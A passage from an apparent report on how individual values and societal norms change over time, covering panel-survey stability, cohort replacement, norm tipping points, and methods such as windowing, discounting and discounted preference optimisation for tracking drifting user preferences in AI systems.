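These results come only from people who kept answering. Of the 7,453 Australians who completed Lake and colleagues' first survey, fewer than four in ten completed the last. Those who dropped out were younger and cared more about stimulation, pleasure, achievement and power. Leijen and colleagues kept only 24% of their original sample, and that group was older than the full panel. Since young people's values change more, the panels probably make the population look more stable than it is.

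### Correcting for noise

A correlation of 0.60 between two surveys could mean that people changed a lot, or that the questionnaire is noisy. Psychologists separate the two by estimating the questionnaire's reliability, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people. They then divide:

true correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of first survey × reliability of second survey)

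If the observed correlation over three years is 0.60 and the reliability is 0.80 both times, the true correlation is 0.60 / 0.80, or 0.75. Real change over the three years therefore accounts for the drop from 1 to 0.75, and noise accounts for the further drop to 0.60.

The corrected three-year correlation of 0.75 is consistent with at least two kinds of change. Changes may accumulate, so that each one becomes the starting point for the next. The true correlation would then be multiplied by 0.75 every three years and fall to about 0.38 after ten years (0.75 raised to the power of 10/3). Alternatively, each person may fluctuate around a fixed point, for example by caring more about security during a bad year at work and then returning to normal. If these fluctuations fade within three years, the true correlation between surveys ten years apart will be the same as between surveys three years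 apart.

| Years between surveys | True correlation if change accumulates | What researchers would observe | True correlation with a fixed point | What researchers would observe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 6 | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 12 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.60 |

Two surveys three years apart cannot show whether people's values fluctuate around a fixed point or change cumulatively, but adding a third several years later can. The difference matters a great deal for the assumption that values are fixed, because old answers are as informative as recent ones and should be pooled if people only fluctuate, but gradually become misleading if change accumulates.

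Leijen and colleagues found that the observed correlation between people's value scores in two surveys averaged 0.54 when the surveys were one year apart, 0.53 at three years and 0.44 at twelve. The seven values they measured with more than one phrase had an average reliability of 0.69, which puts the true one-year correlation at about 0.78. The observed twelve-year correlation would have been below 0.05 if all of that change had accumulated year after year, and about 0.53 if people had only fluctuated around fixed points.

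The actual figure is much closer to the second prediction but doesn't match it. A mixture of the two processes fits better, with people's answers varying a lot from year to year around a position that itself moves slowly. Dividing the twelve-year correlation by the one-year correlation gives 0.82, and reliability cancels out of this ratio as long as it stays the same. There is no sign that the decline was levelling off. The correlation fell by between 1% and 2% a year over the first three years, and by about 2% a year after that.

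The German general-population panel has a nine-year gap between surveys, from 1995 to 2004. Correlations for the four groups of values averaged 0.45 across that gap, compared with 0.54 over the previous three years. If change had kept accumulating at the earlier rate, the nine-year average would have been about 0.25, given a reliability of 0.80. Age could partly explain why it was higher, since the participants were in their late twenties and early thirties during the gap, when values are becoming steadier.

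This helps explain why researchers who look at similar data disagree about whether adult values settle. Smallenbroek and colleagues conclude that values keep developing throughout adulthood, and note that about 45% of the variation in the activists' scores was within individuals. Smallenbroek and Stanciu attribute about half of the variation in the Dutch panel to change within people. But these shares include noise and temporary fluctuation. Differences in people's long-term trends explained only about 3% to 6% of the variation among the activists, up to 10% in the German general population and about 2% in the Netherlands. Adult values do keep changing, but most of the movement in a person's scores is temporary.

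### Do people update or return to where they were?

In *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, the sociologists Kiley and Vaisey (2020) developed a test for lasting change that needs only three surveys. They applied it to 183 items from the General Social Survey, which interviewed panels of American adults three times over four years. Most of the items concern attitudes, beliefs and habits, such as views on abortion or how often people go to church, so they are narrower than Schwartz's values.

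Kiley and Vaisey compare two models. In the active updating model, people start from their previous answer and revise it, and the revision lasts. The best prediction of the third answer is then the second one, and the first adds nothing. In the settled dispositions model, people have a baseline and depart from it only temporarily, so the first and second answers are equally good evidence, and the best prediction is their average. One equation covers both:

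predicted third answer = α + β × [φ × second answer + (1 − φ) × first answer]

Here α is a constant and β measures how predictable people's answers are overall. The key parameter is φ, the weight on the more recent answer. It is 0.5 if people have settled dispositions and approaches 1 if they update their views.

For most items, φ was between 0.5 and 0.6, and 75 of the 183 items showed no evidence of updating. Equal weights are appropriate for settled dispositions, so these results favor methods that pool old and new evidence. Over four years, giving a person's older answer the same weight as the newer one would usually reduce accuracy only slightly.

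One item asked whether a woman should be able to get a legal abortion if she became pregnant as a result of rape. Of the 2,259 people who answered three times, 257 changed their answer between the first and second surveys. If the underlying views of all 257 were stable, about half would repeat their new answer in the third survey by chance. 147 did, which is 18 more than expected. Kiley and Vaisey take this as evidence of lasting change in less than 1% of the sample. The number is probably about twice as high. If 37 people had changed their minds for good and half of the other 220 had repeated their new answer by chance, the total would also be 147. That would still be less than 2% of participants.

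Updating was more common for some items, and strongest for confidence in the executive branch of the federal government. The president changed during the study, though, so people were judging a different administration. Opinions on gay rights, a prominent political issue at the time, also showed lasting change, as did party membership, churchgoing and gun ownership. Age made a clear difference for 22 items, and on most of these younger people updated more. For political ideology and whether people can be trusted, there was no evidence of updating after age 30.

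The test can't detect a shift that moves everyone's answers by the same amount in the same direction, because the constant α absorbs the shift and φ stays the same. A society could therefore become much more tolerant while the test still classified every item as settled. The earlier distinction between rank-order stability and mean-level change applies here too. A developer who relied on φ alone could miss a change that affected all users at once.

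In *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, Vaisey and Kiley (2021) repeated the analysis with a second method, which uses all three answers instead of only predicting the last. The settled model fitted better in 71% of 536 cases (each case is one item in one panel) and the updating model in 16%, with the rest inconclusive. They stress that people with settled dispositions may still change their answers often, provided the changes don't last.

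Four years may be too short to detect change as gradual as the Dutch correlations suggest. In *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023), the sociologist Lersch used panels that ran for up to 36 years and gave each person their own trend line, which could slope up or down. This model fitted better than either of Kiley and Vaisey's for 297 of 428 questions. Their settled model fitted best for 112, and their updating model for none. The trends were small, however. People moved by an average of about 0.07 standard deviations in ten years.

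Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues point out in *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture* that both sides by then agreed on the basic facts. People change a little on most things, and counting the questions that show any change does not show how much people change. The researchers therefore measured the amount, using 609 questions from seven panels in five countries. Stable differences between people typically accounted for 55% to 70% of the variation in answers, lasting change for 3% to 8%, and noise and temporary fluctuation for the rest. Leaving the noise aside, lasting change made up about 9% of the remaining variation for the median question, and never more than 26%.

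Questions about religious identity, gender roles and civil liberties showed the least lasting change. The questions that showed the most tended to concern things that had changed, such as the government or the respondent's finances. These estimates assume that each person moves in a straight line, so someone who became more religious for five years and then less religious for five would count as fluctuating. The estimates also depend on the length of the study. When Edelmann and colleagues dropped each participant's last survey, the share due to lasting change usually fell, as expected if some of the change accumulates.

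## How fast the norms of whole societies change

A society's opinions can change even if hardly any of its members change theirs. In 1972, more than 40% of American adults supported a law against interracial marriage. Three decades later, as Kiley and Vaisey recount, the view was so uncommon that the General Social Survey dropped the question. Some supporters of the law may have changed their minds, but others had died, and the new adults who took their place had grown up in different conditions. Sociologists call this cohort replacement, where a cohort is everyone born in the same period.

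Most long-running surveys record people's own opinions, which are only indirect evidence of norms because norms also depend on what people expect of one another. These surveys are still the best available evidence of how quickly societies change.

### Separating replacement from personal change

Suppose an adult population has three generations of equal size, each 20 points more tolerant of some practice than the one before it.

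| Generation | Support in 2000 | Support in 2020 if nobody changes | Support in 2020 if everyone also shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Born 1920–39 | 20% | – | – |
| Born 1940–59 | 40% | 40% | 50% |
| Born 1960–79 | 60% | 60% | 70% |
| Born 1980–99 | – | 80% | 90% |
| All adults | 40% | 60% | 70% |

If nobody changes their views, support still rises by 20 points in 20 years because younger generations replace older ones. In the last column, people in every generation also change their views, making each generation 10 points more tolerant than its year of birth alone would predict, so support rises by 30 points.

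Real surveys cover many birth years and contain noise, so researchers estimate the two parts by regression. Kranjac and Wagmiller (2021), in *Attitudinal Change, Cohort Replacement, and the Liberalization of Attitudes about Same-sex Relationships*, use a method developed by the sociologist Glenn Firebaugh. They estimate how much support rises with each later year of birth and with each later survey year, and then multiply:

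replacement = rise per birth year × change in the average birth year

personal change = rise per survey year × years between surveys

In the example, replacement is 1 × 20 = 20 points and personal change is 0.5 × 20 = 10 points.

Kranjac and Wagmiller applied this to 39,772 answers to a General Social Survey question about sexual relations between two adults of the same sex. The share of Americans who called them "not wrong at all" rose from 11.8% in 1973 to 58.3% in 2018, about one point a year. Personal change accounted for 58% of the rise and replacement for 37%. The method assumes straight-line trends, so the parts do not add up exactly. Dividing the results for each period by its length gives very different rates:

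| Period | Total change per year | From replacement | From personal change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1973–1991 | +0.2 points | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| 1991–2002 | +1.5 points | +0.4 | +0.9 |
| 2002–2018 | +1.7 points | +0.5 | +1.3 |

The effect of generational replacement was fairly steady, while the effect of people changing their minds went from slightly negative to more than twice the size of replacement. Someone who knew each generation's views in 1991 could have forecast the effect of replacement reasonably well, but not the much larger effect of people changing their minds.

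But this question is unusual. *A Rough and Ready Approach to Aging and Cohort Replacement* (Davis, 2010) examined 178 General Social Survey items and concluded that cohort replacement was by far the strongest driver of change. That fits the panel studies, in which most adults' answers show little lasting change.

The same pattern appears in other countries. *Opinions on hard-to-discuss topics change more via cohort replacement* (Restrepo Ochoa and Vaisey, 2024) analysed 56 questions that the World Values Survey asked in eight countries between 1981 and 2020. Most answers barely changed. Few shifted by more than 0.8 standard deviations, which would be about 0.02 a year over the full period. The main exception was views on whether homosexuality is justifiable, which changed greatly in most of the countries.

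Restrepo Ochoa and Vaisey attribute most of the change on homosexuality to replacement. This is compatible with Kranjac and Wagmiller's result, despite the apparent contradiction, because the two studies measure different things. Restrepo Ochoa and Vaisey compare how well two models explain individual answers. The first uses only people's birth years, and the second also allows for change within each cohort over time. Their measure, τ, is the ratio of the first model's explanatory power to the second's, so it is 1 if the second explains nothing extra. τ can be high even when personal change is substantial, because differences between generations explain a lot of the variation within every survey. In the last column of the invented example, a third of the rise comes from personal change, yet τ is above 0.95. The American figure for homosexuality was only about 0.67, so it is also consistent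 with substantial personal change.

Restrepo Ochoa and Vaisey also asked 802 people how hard their compatriots would find it to discuss each question. Views on harder topics did not clearly change more or less than views on easier ones, but a larger share of the change came from younger generations replacing older ones. People may hold these views more deeply, or may rarely hear anything that would make them reconsider. Most of the questions on which people changed their minds concerned child-rearing and confidence in institutions. In Argentina, for example, confidence in the courts shifted around the time of the trials of the military dictatorship.

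### Fast, slow and reversing trends

The polling company Gallup first asked Americans about same-sex marriage in 1996, when 27% thought it should be legal, according to Newsday. By 2022, support had reached 71%, and Gallup's *U.S. Same-Sex Marriage Support Holds at 71% High* gave the same figure for 2023. By May 2026, it had fallen to 65%, according to The Journal's *Attitudes toward same-sex marriage and transgender issues are shifting, Gallup poll shows*. Most of the fall came from Republicans, whose support dropped from 49% in 2023 to 37%.

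The 2026 poll of 1,001 adults had a margin of error of 4 points, according to Star Observer's *Support For Same-Sex Marriage Drops In The US After Years Of Growth* (2026). If the 2023 poll had the same margin, the margin for the difference between them is about 5.7 points, so chance alone could nearly produce a 6-point fall. A real decline is still likely, because support was 71% two years in a row and there was also a fall on Gallup's question about the morality of gay and lesbian relationships. Gayety's *Support for same sex marriage and transgender rights has declined* (2026) gives the latest figure as 62%, the lowest since 2016.

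The rate of change determines how long an estimate remains usable. Suppose a developer measures an opinion once and can tolerate an error of five points:

| Opinion in the United States | Period | Change per year | Time to move five points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same-sex relations are not wrong at all | 1973–1991 | +0.2 points | 26 years |
| Same-sex marriage should be legal | 1996–2022 | +1.7 points | 3 years |
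| Same-sex marriage should be legal | 2023–2026 | −2.0 points | 2½ years |
| The same, Republicans only | 2023–2026 | −4.0 points | 15 months |

Extending a past trend does not always improve an estimate. A developer who extended the 1996–2022 trend from 2023 would have predicted 76% support in 2026, 11 points too high. Assuming that opinion was fixed at 71% would have been only 6 points too high.

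Attitudes towards social groups have changed in a similar way. In *Patterns of Implicit and Explicit Attitudes*, Charlesworth and Banaji (2022) used 7.1 million tests that Americans took on the Project Implicit website between 2007 and 2020. Respondents rated their preference between two groups from −3 to 3, where zero means no preference. They also took the Implicit Association Test, which measures how much faster people sort pictures and words when, for example, "thin" shares a key with "good" than when "fat" does. The researchers weighted the data so that the mix of ages, political views and other characteristics stayed constant.

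| Preference | 2007 | 2020 | Change per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight over gay people, stated | 0.68 | 0.17 | −0.036 |
| White over Black people, stated | 0.32 | 0.01 | −0.022 |
| Straight over gay people, implicit | 0.33 | 0.12 | −0.016 |
| Non-disabled over disabled people, implicit | 0.50 | 0.49 | −0.001 |

The implicit preference for non-disabled people hardly moved in 14 years, so an estimate from 2007 would still have been about as accurate in 2020. The other three preferences fell steadily, and statistical forecasts suggested they would keep falling.

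*Patterns of Implicit and Explicit Attitudes V* (Charlesworth, Doyle and Banaji, 2026) added 2.5 million respondents from 2021 to 2024 and found that the declines in bias had stalled or reversed. Some of the paper's percentages exaggerate the reversal because they divide small changes by starting values near zero. The 10% rise in stated anti-gay bias is about 0.01 on the seven-point scale. The 79% rise in stated racial bias is a move from −0.04 to −0.01, which brought the average closer to neutral. The forecasts' 95% intervals were also wide enough to contain at least 90% of the monthly averages for each attitude.

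The two periods show how hard it is to choose between a fixed estimate and a trend. From 2017 to 2020, average stated racial bias was forecast to fall by 0.09 and actually fell by 0.13, so following the trend was much better than assuming no change. From 2021 to 2024, it was forecast to fall by another 0.08 but rose by 0.03, so assuming no change would have been better.

Although the national average for stated anti-gay bias barely changed, conservatives and liberals moved in opposite directions. Among conservatives, the average rose from 0.82 to 1.11 in four years, or about 0.07 a year, which is twice as fast as the national average had fallen before 2020. Among liberals, it fell from −0.38 to −0.45, which means their preference for gay people grew. A system that tracked only the national average would have detected almost no change while becoming less accurate for both groups.

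Age differences make the future harder to predict. Younger respondents had previously shown the largest declines in bias, but from 2021 to 2024 their stated bias on sexuality rose from −0.17 to −0.01, while that of older respondents rose only from 0.24 to 0.27. As younger generations replace older ones, average bias will still fall as long as the young are less biased than the old, but it will fall by less if the gap keeps narrowing. Project Implicit's respondents are volunteers, two-thirds of them women and about half liberal, and weighting cannot fully correct for who chooses to visit the site.

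### Why a norm can change suddenly

Replacement takes decades, yet some norms collapse within a few years. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's account helps explain why. As a review of her book *Norms in the Wild* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* describes it, whether people prefer to follow a norm depends on what they expect others to do (their empirical expectations) and to approve of (their normative expectations). Someone may therefore follow a norm she dislikes, and stop once she learns that others no longer follow it or no longer care.

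The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes norms of this kind as equilibria supported by self-fulfilling expectations. Everyone conforms because they expect everyone else to, and their conformity confirms the expectation. Even an unpopular norm can persist this way, but a change in expectations can undo it.

An example adapted from the sociologist Mark Granovetter's work on thresholds in the 1970s shows how abruptly a norm can change. Ten office workers all dislike wearing ties. The first will stop wearing one regardless of what the others do, the second will stop once one colleague has, the third once two have, and so on up to the tenth, who needs nine. After the first worker stops, the second does too, then the third, and soon nobody wears a tie. But if the second worker needs two colleagues to go first instead of one, only the first worker stops, even though a survey of opinions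 about ties would give identical results in both cases.

### Experiments on tipping points

In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) tested whether a determined minority could overturn an established convention. They recruited 194 people online and randomly assigned them to ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, they paired group members at random, and both partners proposed a name for a pictured face. Partners earned money if their names matched and lost money if they didn't. Participants saw only their own and their partner's choices, and did not know the size of the group. Every group soon settled on a single name.

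The researchers then added confederates who always used a different name. In five groups, confederates made up less than 25% of the population, and on average only 6% of the other participants used the new name by the final round. In the five groups with 25% to 31% confederates, 72% to 100% did. In one pair of groups, a single extra confederate determined whether the new name spread.

The largest minority that failed was 21% and the smallest that succeeded was 25%, so the tipping point in this game lay between them. This matched the prediction of a simple model in which people choose whichever name has worked best in their last dozen or so encounters. In that model, the minority needed grows as people remember more encounters, but stays well below half.

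Centola and colleagues caution that the 25% threshold is not universal. Their participants had no attachment to the original name beyond the money they earned by coordinating. The experiment also tested only part of Bicchieri's account, because participants had reason to care which name their partners would use but no reason to think either name was morally right. Norms about sex, religion or fairness also involve disapproval, and the experiment could not measure how much that raises the threshold. Because it included only ten groups, it provides better evidence that tipping points exist than of where they lie.

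Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2021), in *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, studied norms that had become harmful. Participants' preferences changed gradually, so each person had to weigh the benefit of departing from the norm against the penalty for not conforming. A threshold model correctly predicted whether the norm would change in 96% of the experimental societies. When participants chose the penalty themselves, they set it too high, and harmful norms persisted. The people who started a change tended to be more tolerant of risk and to dislike conformity more.

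The researchers knew their participants' preferences because they had assigned the payoffs. *Social tipping points and forecasting norm change* acknowledges that outside the laboratory it is difficult to tell whether a norm still reflects what people want. An AI system that learns from behaviour could therefore be wrong about people's preferences for years before the norm changes. If the norm then collapses, the system's record of people's behaviour could become outdated within months, even though their preferences have hardly changed.

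### Applying survey trends to an AI system's users

A developer can use repeated surveys to measure how fast average opinion is changing and whether the generations differ, but only a panel that follows the same people can detect individual changes that cancel out in the average. Repeated surveys also leave the cause of a trend uncertain. Restrepo Ochoa and Vaisey explain that a regression cannot fully separate the effects of ageing, historical events and generation, because a person's age is the survey year minus the birth year. Forecasts depend on the cause. If a generation became less tolerant because it grew older, the next generation may well do the same, but if it was reacting to a particular event, there is less reason to expect a repeat. The effect of a widely used AI system would be just as hard to isolate if it reached every generation at once.

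A system's users can also change much faster than the population. Suppose a service replaces a fifth of its users every year, and support for some policy is 10 points higher among the newcomers than among the people who leave. Average support among users will rise by two points in a year without anyone changing their mind, which is faster than support for same-sex marriage rose nationally. The developer can detect this with the same decomposition by using the date people joined instead of their year of birth.

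To learn about norms, developers would need to ask people whether they approve of a practice and also what they think others do and approve of. Those expectations hold a norm in place, and a survey of approval alone misses them. Asking both could reveal a norm that most people follow but few support. Such a norm may be close to collapse, but the timing would still be hard to predict, because it can depend on whether one person needs to see one or two colleagues abandon the norm first.

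## The mathematics of estimating values that move

A developer who knows roughly how fast people's values change still has to decide how much to use their older answers. Using only recent answers leaves little data, so noise can distort the estimate. Adding older answers reduces the effect of noise but may bring in values people no longer hold. The best compromise depends on how fast values drift and how noisy the answers are.

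### How far back to pool

Suppose an assistant estimates once per session how much a user cares about security. The user's true score rises by v between sessions, and each session's estimate has a typical random error of s. The assistant estimates the current score by averaging its estimates from the last w sessions.

The newest estimate is up to date, the one before it is out of date by v, and the oldest by (w − 1) × v. Their average is therefore too low by v(w − 1)/2. Averaging also shrinks the squared random error from s² to s²/w. Together, these give

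squared error = v²(w − 1)²/4 + s²/w

A longer window increases the first term and reduces the second. Setting the derivative to zero shows that the total is smallest when w²(w − 1) = 2s²/v². With v = 0.01 and s = 0.2, the right-hand side is 800 and the best window is about 10 sessions. If drift is ten times slower, the best window is about 43 sessions.

| Drift per session | Sessions averaged | Error from old data | Random error | Typical total error |
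|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 0 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 0.045 | 0.063 | 0.078 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.495 | 0.020 | 0.495 |
| 0.001 | 20 | 0.010 | 0.045 | 0.046 |
| 0.001 | 43 | 0.021 | 0.030 | 0.037 |
| 0.001 | 100 | 0.050 | 0.020 | 0.053 |

With the faster drift, pooling 100 sessions is worse than using only the latest one. With the slower drift, an assistant that has only 20 sessions should pool all of them, so the fixed-values model is the right one even though the user's values are changing.

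Values are therefore stable enough to model as fixed, using the pooled average of the whole record, if the record is no longer than the best window. This holds when the total drift over the record is less than about 1.4 times the random error of the pooled average, which is s/√n for n sessions.

The best window depends on how noisy the data is as well as on how fast people's values change. Halving the noise shortens it by more than a third, because there is less random error for old data to average out. A company with millions of judgements should therefore discard old ones sooner than an assistant that has seen one user make twenty choices. American support for same-sex marriage was at one time rising by 1.7 points a year. If annual polls had a random error of two points, the best window during that rise would have been two polls, compared with six for an opinion that moved by 0.2 points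 a year.

The formula assumes steady drift in one direction. If each session's change is equally likely to go up or down, the changes partly cancel out, and the squared error is roughly v²w/3 + s²/w. With steps of 0.01, the best window is then about 35 sessions instead of 10. If a person's values only fluctuate around a fixed point, pooling all sessions is still the best way to estimate that point.

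Fitting a trend line works better than averaging if drift is steady and there is enough data. With 100 sessions and a drift of 0.01, the line's typical error for the latest session is 0.04, about half the error from averaging over the best window. With only 20 sessions, the line's error is 0.086. If drift is 0.001, that is almost twice the error from averaging all 20. A fitted line will also be wrong if the trend reverses, as several opinion trends have.

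These figures measure the error at the latest session. If the estimate stays in use for another 50 sessions while the user's values drift by 0.01 each time, it falls behind by a further 0.5, whatever window was chosen.

The same trade-off appears in more complicated problems. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (Sivakumar, Shen and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for inferring an agent's goal while the agent is still learning how to reach it. The method groups consecutive episodes into bundles and treats the agent's behaviour as constant within each bundle. The upper bound on its error has two terms that grow with the size of the bundle and the speed of change, and one that shrinks as the bundle grows.

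### Windows, discounts, change points and moving scores

The simplest remedy is a sliding window, in which the system keeps only the last w sessions. The drawback is that a session keeps its full weight until it leaves the window, then loses all of it at once.

Exponential discounting gradually reduces the weight of older sessions. A session k sessions before the latest gets the weight γ^k, where γ is between 0 and 1. In the faster-drift example, the best γ is about 0.81, so the latest session has a weight of 1, the one before it 0.81, and the one ten sessions before the latest 0.12. The typical error is 0.078, the same as with the best window.

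Change-point detection suits sudden changes. The system tries every possible change date, fits one score before it and another after it, and checks how much better the two scores explain the record than a single score would. Alice chose salad nine times out of ten in January and three times out of ten in June. Separate scores for the two months make her choices about 60 times more probable than a single score does. For Ben, who chose salad six times out of ten in each month, separate scores make no difference.

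Extra scores always fit at least as well as a single score, so the system has to penalise them. Giving Alice a separate score for each of her twenty choices would fit perfectly and make the record about 700,000 times more probable than a single score would, but it would treat every slip as a change in her values. One common penalty subtracts half the logarithm of the number of choices from the logarithm of the record's probability for each extra quantity. For Alice, adding a second score and a date for the change raises the logarithm of the probability by 4.1, and the penalty is about 3.0, so the system would infer that she had changed.

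A state-space model describes the drift itself. It treats the current value as the previous value plus a random step, and each measurement as the current value plus noise. After every session, the system moves its estimate part of the way towards the new measurement:

new estimate = old estimate + K × (new measurement − old estimate)

K lies between 0 and 1, and is larger when values move quickly or the measurement is precise. With random steps of 0.01 and noise of 0.2, K settles at about 0.05. The weight of each old session then shrinks by about 5% with each new session, which is the same as discounting with γ = 0.95. Unlike simple discounting, the model also tracks the estimate's uncertainty. This uncertainty grows during a long gap, so the next measurement gets more weight.

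All four methods depend on knowing roughly how much of the variation is drift. If K is too large, the estimate follows the noise, and if K is too small, the estimate lags behind the person's values. A long record can help distinguish drift from noise, because drift makes distant sessions differ more than neighbouring ones, but a short record contains little such evidence.

With choices between pairs, the ability to track shifts also depends on how preferences are structured. Suk and Agarwal (2023), in *When Can We Track Significant Preference Shifts in Dueling Bandits?*, study programs that repeatedly offer two options and see only which one wins. They prove that such a program can keep its losses close to a standard target, without knowing in advance how many important shifts will occur, if preferences meet two conditions. The first is that when A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A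 beats C at least as reliably as A beats B and as B beats C. The second is that A's advantage over C is no larger than the sum of A's advantage over B and B's advantage over C. The Bradley-Terry model satisfies both conditions. If only the first holds, no program can achieve the target in every case.

### Discounting old judgements in language models

Son and colleagues apply discounting to direct preference optimisation, which adjusts a language model directly from judges' comparisons. Their training error is

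loss = −Σ γ^(T − t − 1) × log P(chosen answer beats rejected answer)

Here T is the present and t is the time step at which the judge made the comparison, so the newest comparisons have a weight of 1. P comes from the Bradley-Terry formula. An answer's score is a constant times the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the model in training to its probability under the original model. Training therefore makes the chosen answers more likely relative to the rejected ones, and recent comparisons have the most effect. Setting γ to 1 restores the ordinary method.

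The researchers also prove a limit on how far the trained model can fall short of the best possible one. They represent preferences at each time step as a list of d numbers and add up how far the list moves from each step to the next. The total must stay within a drift budget, B, whether the movement is sudden or gradual. With γ set to 1 − √(B/(dT)), the limit shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/4), where n is the number of comparisons. Standard methods achieve n^(−1/2) when preferences are fixed. Halving the limit therefore takes sixteen times as much data when preferences drift, compared with four times when they are fixed.

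This guarantee requires the developer to know the budget in advance and the data to cover every time step, and its proof applies to a simplified class of models. The budget also has to stay small as data accumulate. If people drift at a steady rate, B grows with T and the limit stops shrinking. This follows from the window formula, because once the record is longer than the best window, adding older sessions doesn't help.

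For their main tests, Son and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 on records with 100 time steps. They measured how often the model's preference between two answers matched the latest preferences. In one set of tests, which used survey questions about global issues, the simulated users' opinions shifted gradually from those of Americans to those of Germans, Japanese or Brazilians. Discounting was more than 60% accurate, compared with about 55% for the ordinary method. Adding the date to each prompt made little difference.

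In other tests, the judgements switched partway through from one reward model's to another's, or from scores for helpfulness to scores for safety. Discounting was up to 20 percentage points more accurate when most judgements had changed and the change came late. Suppose every judgement reverses at step 81 of 100. Only 20% of the data is then up to date, so the ordinary method mostly learns the old preferences. With γ = 0.95, a value used in several tests, those last 20 steps receive about 65% of the total weight.

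Son and colleagues simulated drift by swapping countries or reward models, so none of these tests involved people changing their minds. The simulated changes were also much larger than those in most surveys. They kept only survey answers whose popularity differed by at least 20 percentage points between the two countries. They report that discounting and the ordinary method performed equally well when the shift affected no more than 70% of judgements. For the tests on helpfulness and safety, they chose γ using the date of the change, which a developer would rarely know.

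The results suggest that discounting is fairly safe. It matched the ordinary method on a dataset without drift. In a smaller simulation with invented preferences, it was more than 80% accurate for any γ from 0.5 to 0.97, while the accuracy of a sliding window depended more on its length. A developer who is unsure whether preferences have changed may therefore lose little accuracy by discounting mildly.

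### Forgetting only what has changed

Windows and discounts treat everything about a person as equally out of date. Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy (2026) argue in *PEARL* that this wastes good data. A user who used to want short answers and now wants detailed ones probably still wants them to be accurate, but a system that discounts the whole record has to relearn the preference for accuracy. They calculate that if 5 of 128 features change, uniform forgetting adds about 25 times as much uncertainty as necessary.

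One program chooses which of several AI answers to show a user and receives a rating only for that answer. It keeps a running average of its prediction errors for each user. When an error exceeds that average, the program raises its uncertainty estimate for answers with similar features and tries more of them, but leaves its uncertainty estimate for other answers unchanged.

They tested it on PRISM, the collection of people's ratings of AI answers. To simulate drift, they reversed some users' ratings, so that those users' favourite answers became their least favourite. The table shows the average rating of the chosen answers, on a scale from 0 to 1.

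| Users with reversed ratings | No updating | Ordinary updating | PEARL | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.684 | 0.681 | – |
| 25% | 0.604 | 0.631 | 0.651 | 0.548 |
| 50% | 0.541 | 0.601 | 0.641 | 0.542 |
| 75% | 0.480 | 0.621 | 0.667 | 0.537 |

When three-quarters of users changed their preferences, a model that never updated did worse than random choice. Ordinary updating fixed most of this problem, and PEARL scored two to five points higher than ordinary updating. When half the users reversed their preferences, the best sliding window scored only 0.560. The best discounting method scored about 0.616, roughly matching a version of PEARL without selective forgetting. The windows and discounts were used in programs of the same kind, so the comparison doesn't directly test Son and colleagues' training method.

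The simulation also fits the argument poorly, because it reverses all of someone's ratings at once, while the case for selective forgetting rests on people who change in some respects and not in others. The program's drift signal is crude, too. It treated the error as surprisingly large in about 40% of interactions, too often for each one to reflect a real change. These false alarms seem to do little harm, since PEARL did almost as well as ordinary updating when nobody changed.

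Trying unfamiliar answers matters because a system that shows only what it expects a user to like collects little evidence about anything else. *PREFER* (2026) tested a program that produces personalised review summaries on a simulated reader whose interest gradually shifted from one topic to another. Two versions adapted to the change after a lag, and the one that chose material partly at random recovered better.

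Researchers simulate drift because they have few alternatives. *One Adapts to Any* (2026), which presents a reward model that adapts to individual users, notes that existing benchmarks mostly provide snapshots of preferences. *SPRInG* (2026), another personalisation method, observes that real preferences tend to drift gradually within a noisy record. Such drift is much harder to detect than a sudden reversal of every rating.

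*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) reports rare data from a chat system in production. The system's developers collected judgements in successive batches and tested each reward model on batches collected later. Accuracy was only about 55–60% on one type of chat data and 50–55% on another, compared with 50% for guessing. This is weak evidence that anyone's values changed, because the batches may have differed in their conversations, answers and judges. Ruling out those differences would require repeated judgements from the same people on the same answers.

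### Why changing goals are harder to infer from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a person's goal from their actions, which is difficult even when the goal is fixed. For example, someone who walks from A to B may like B or dislike A. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (Shehab, Tercan and Ozay, 2025) explains that this ambiguity gets worse when goals can change, because it can then arise again at every step.

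Imagine someone moving around a grid of 25 squares for 10 steps, with four possible moves each time. Suppose an observer knows the exact probability of every move on every square at every step. That is 1,000 facts. In the standard model of a noisy but sensible person, and leaving out any discount on future rewards, each fact gives an equation:

reward for a move = log(probability of the move) + value of being here now − expected value of the next position

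The observer sees the probabilities but not the values of the positions. If rewards can change at each step, the observer can choose all 250 values freely (25 squares at 10 steps) and calculate rewards that fit the behaviour perfectly. If the goal is fixed, the same 100 rewards apply at all 10 steps. The 1,000 equations then have only 350 unknowns (100 rewards and 250 values), so they rule out many more explanations.

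A goal that can change without restriction can explain any behaviour. When a changing goal fits someone's behaviour better than a fixed one, that is evidence of drift only if the observer has limited how the goal may change.

Shehab and colleagues propose two such limits. The first is to assume as few changes of goal as possible. Their algorithm works backwards from the end of the record, extending each period for as long as a single goal can explain it. They prove that this finds the smallest possible number of changes. The second is to assume that every goal is a mixture of a few shared features, such as speed and safety, whose importance varies over time. Both methods worked in simulated grids. But assuming as few changes as possible makes gradual drift look like a series of sudden shifts, and hides any change that a fixed goal could also explain.

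### When people are still learning what they want

People's choices can also change because they learn more about the options. Someone who has never tried Thai food may order it several times before deciding that she dislikes it, even though her goal of enjoying dinner stays the same. An analyst who pooled her choices would count the early experiments as preferences, and one who fitted a model of drift would infer a change in values that never happened.

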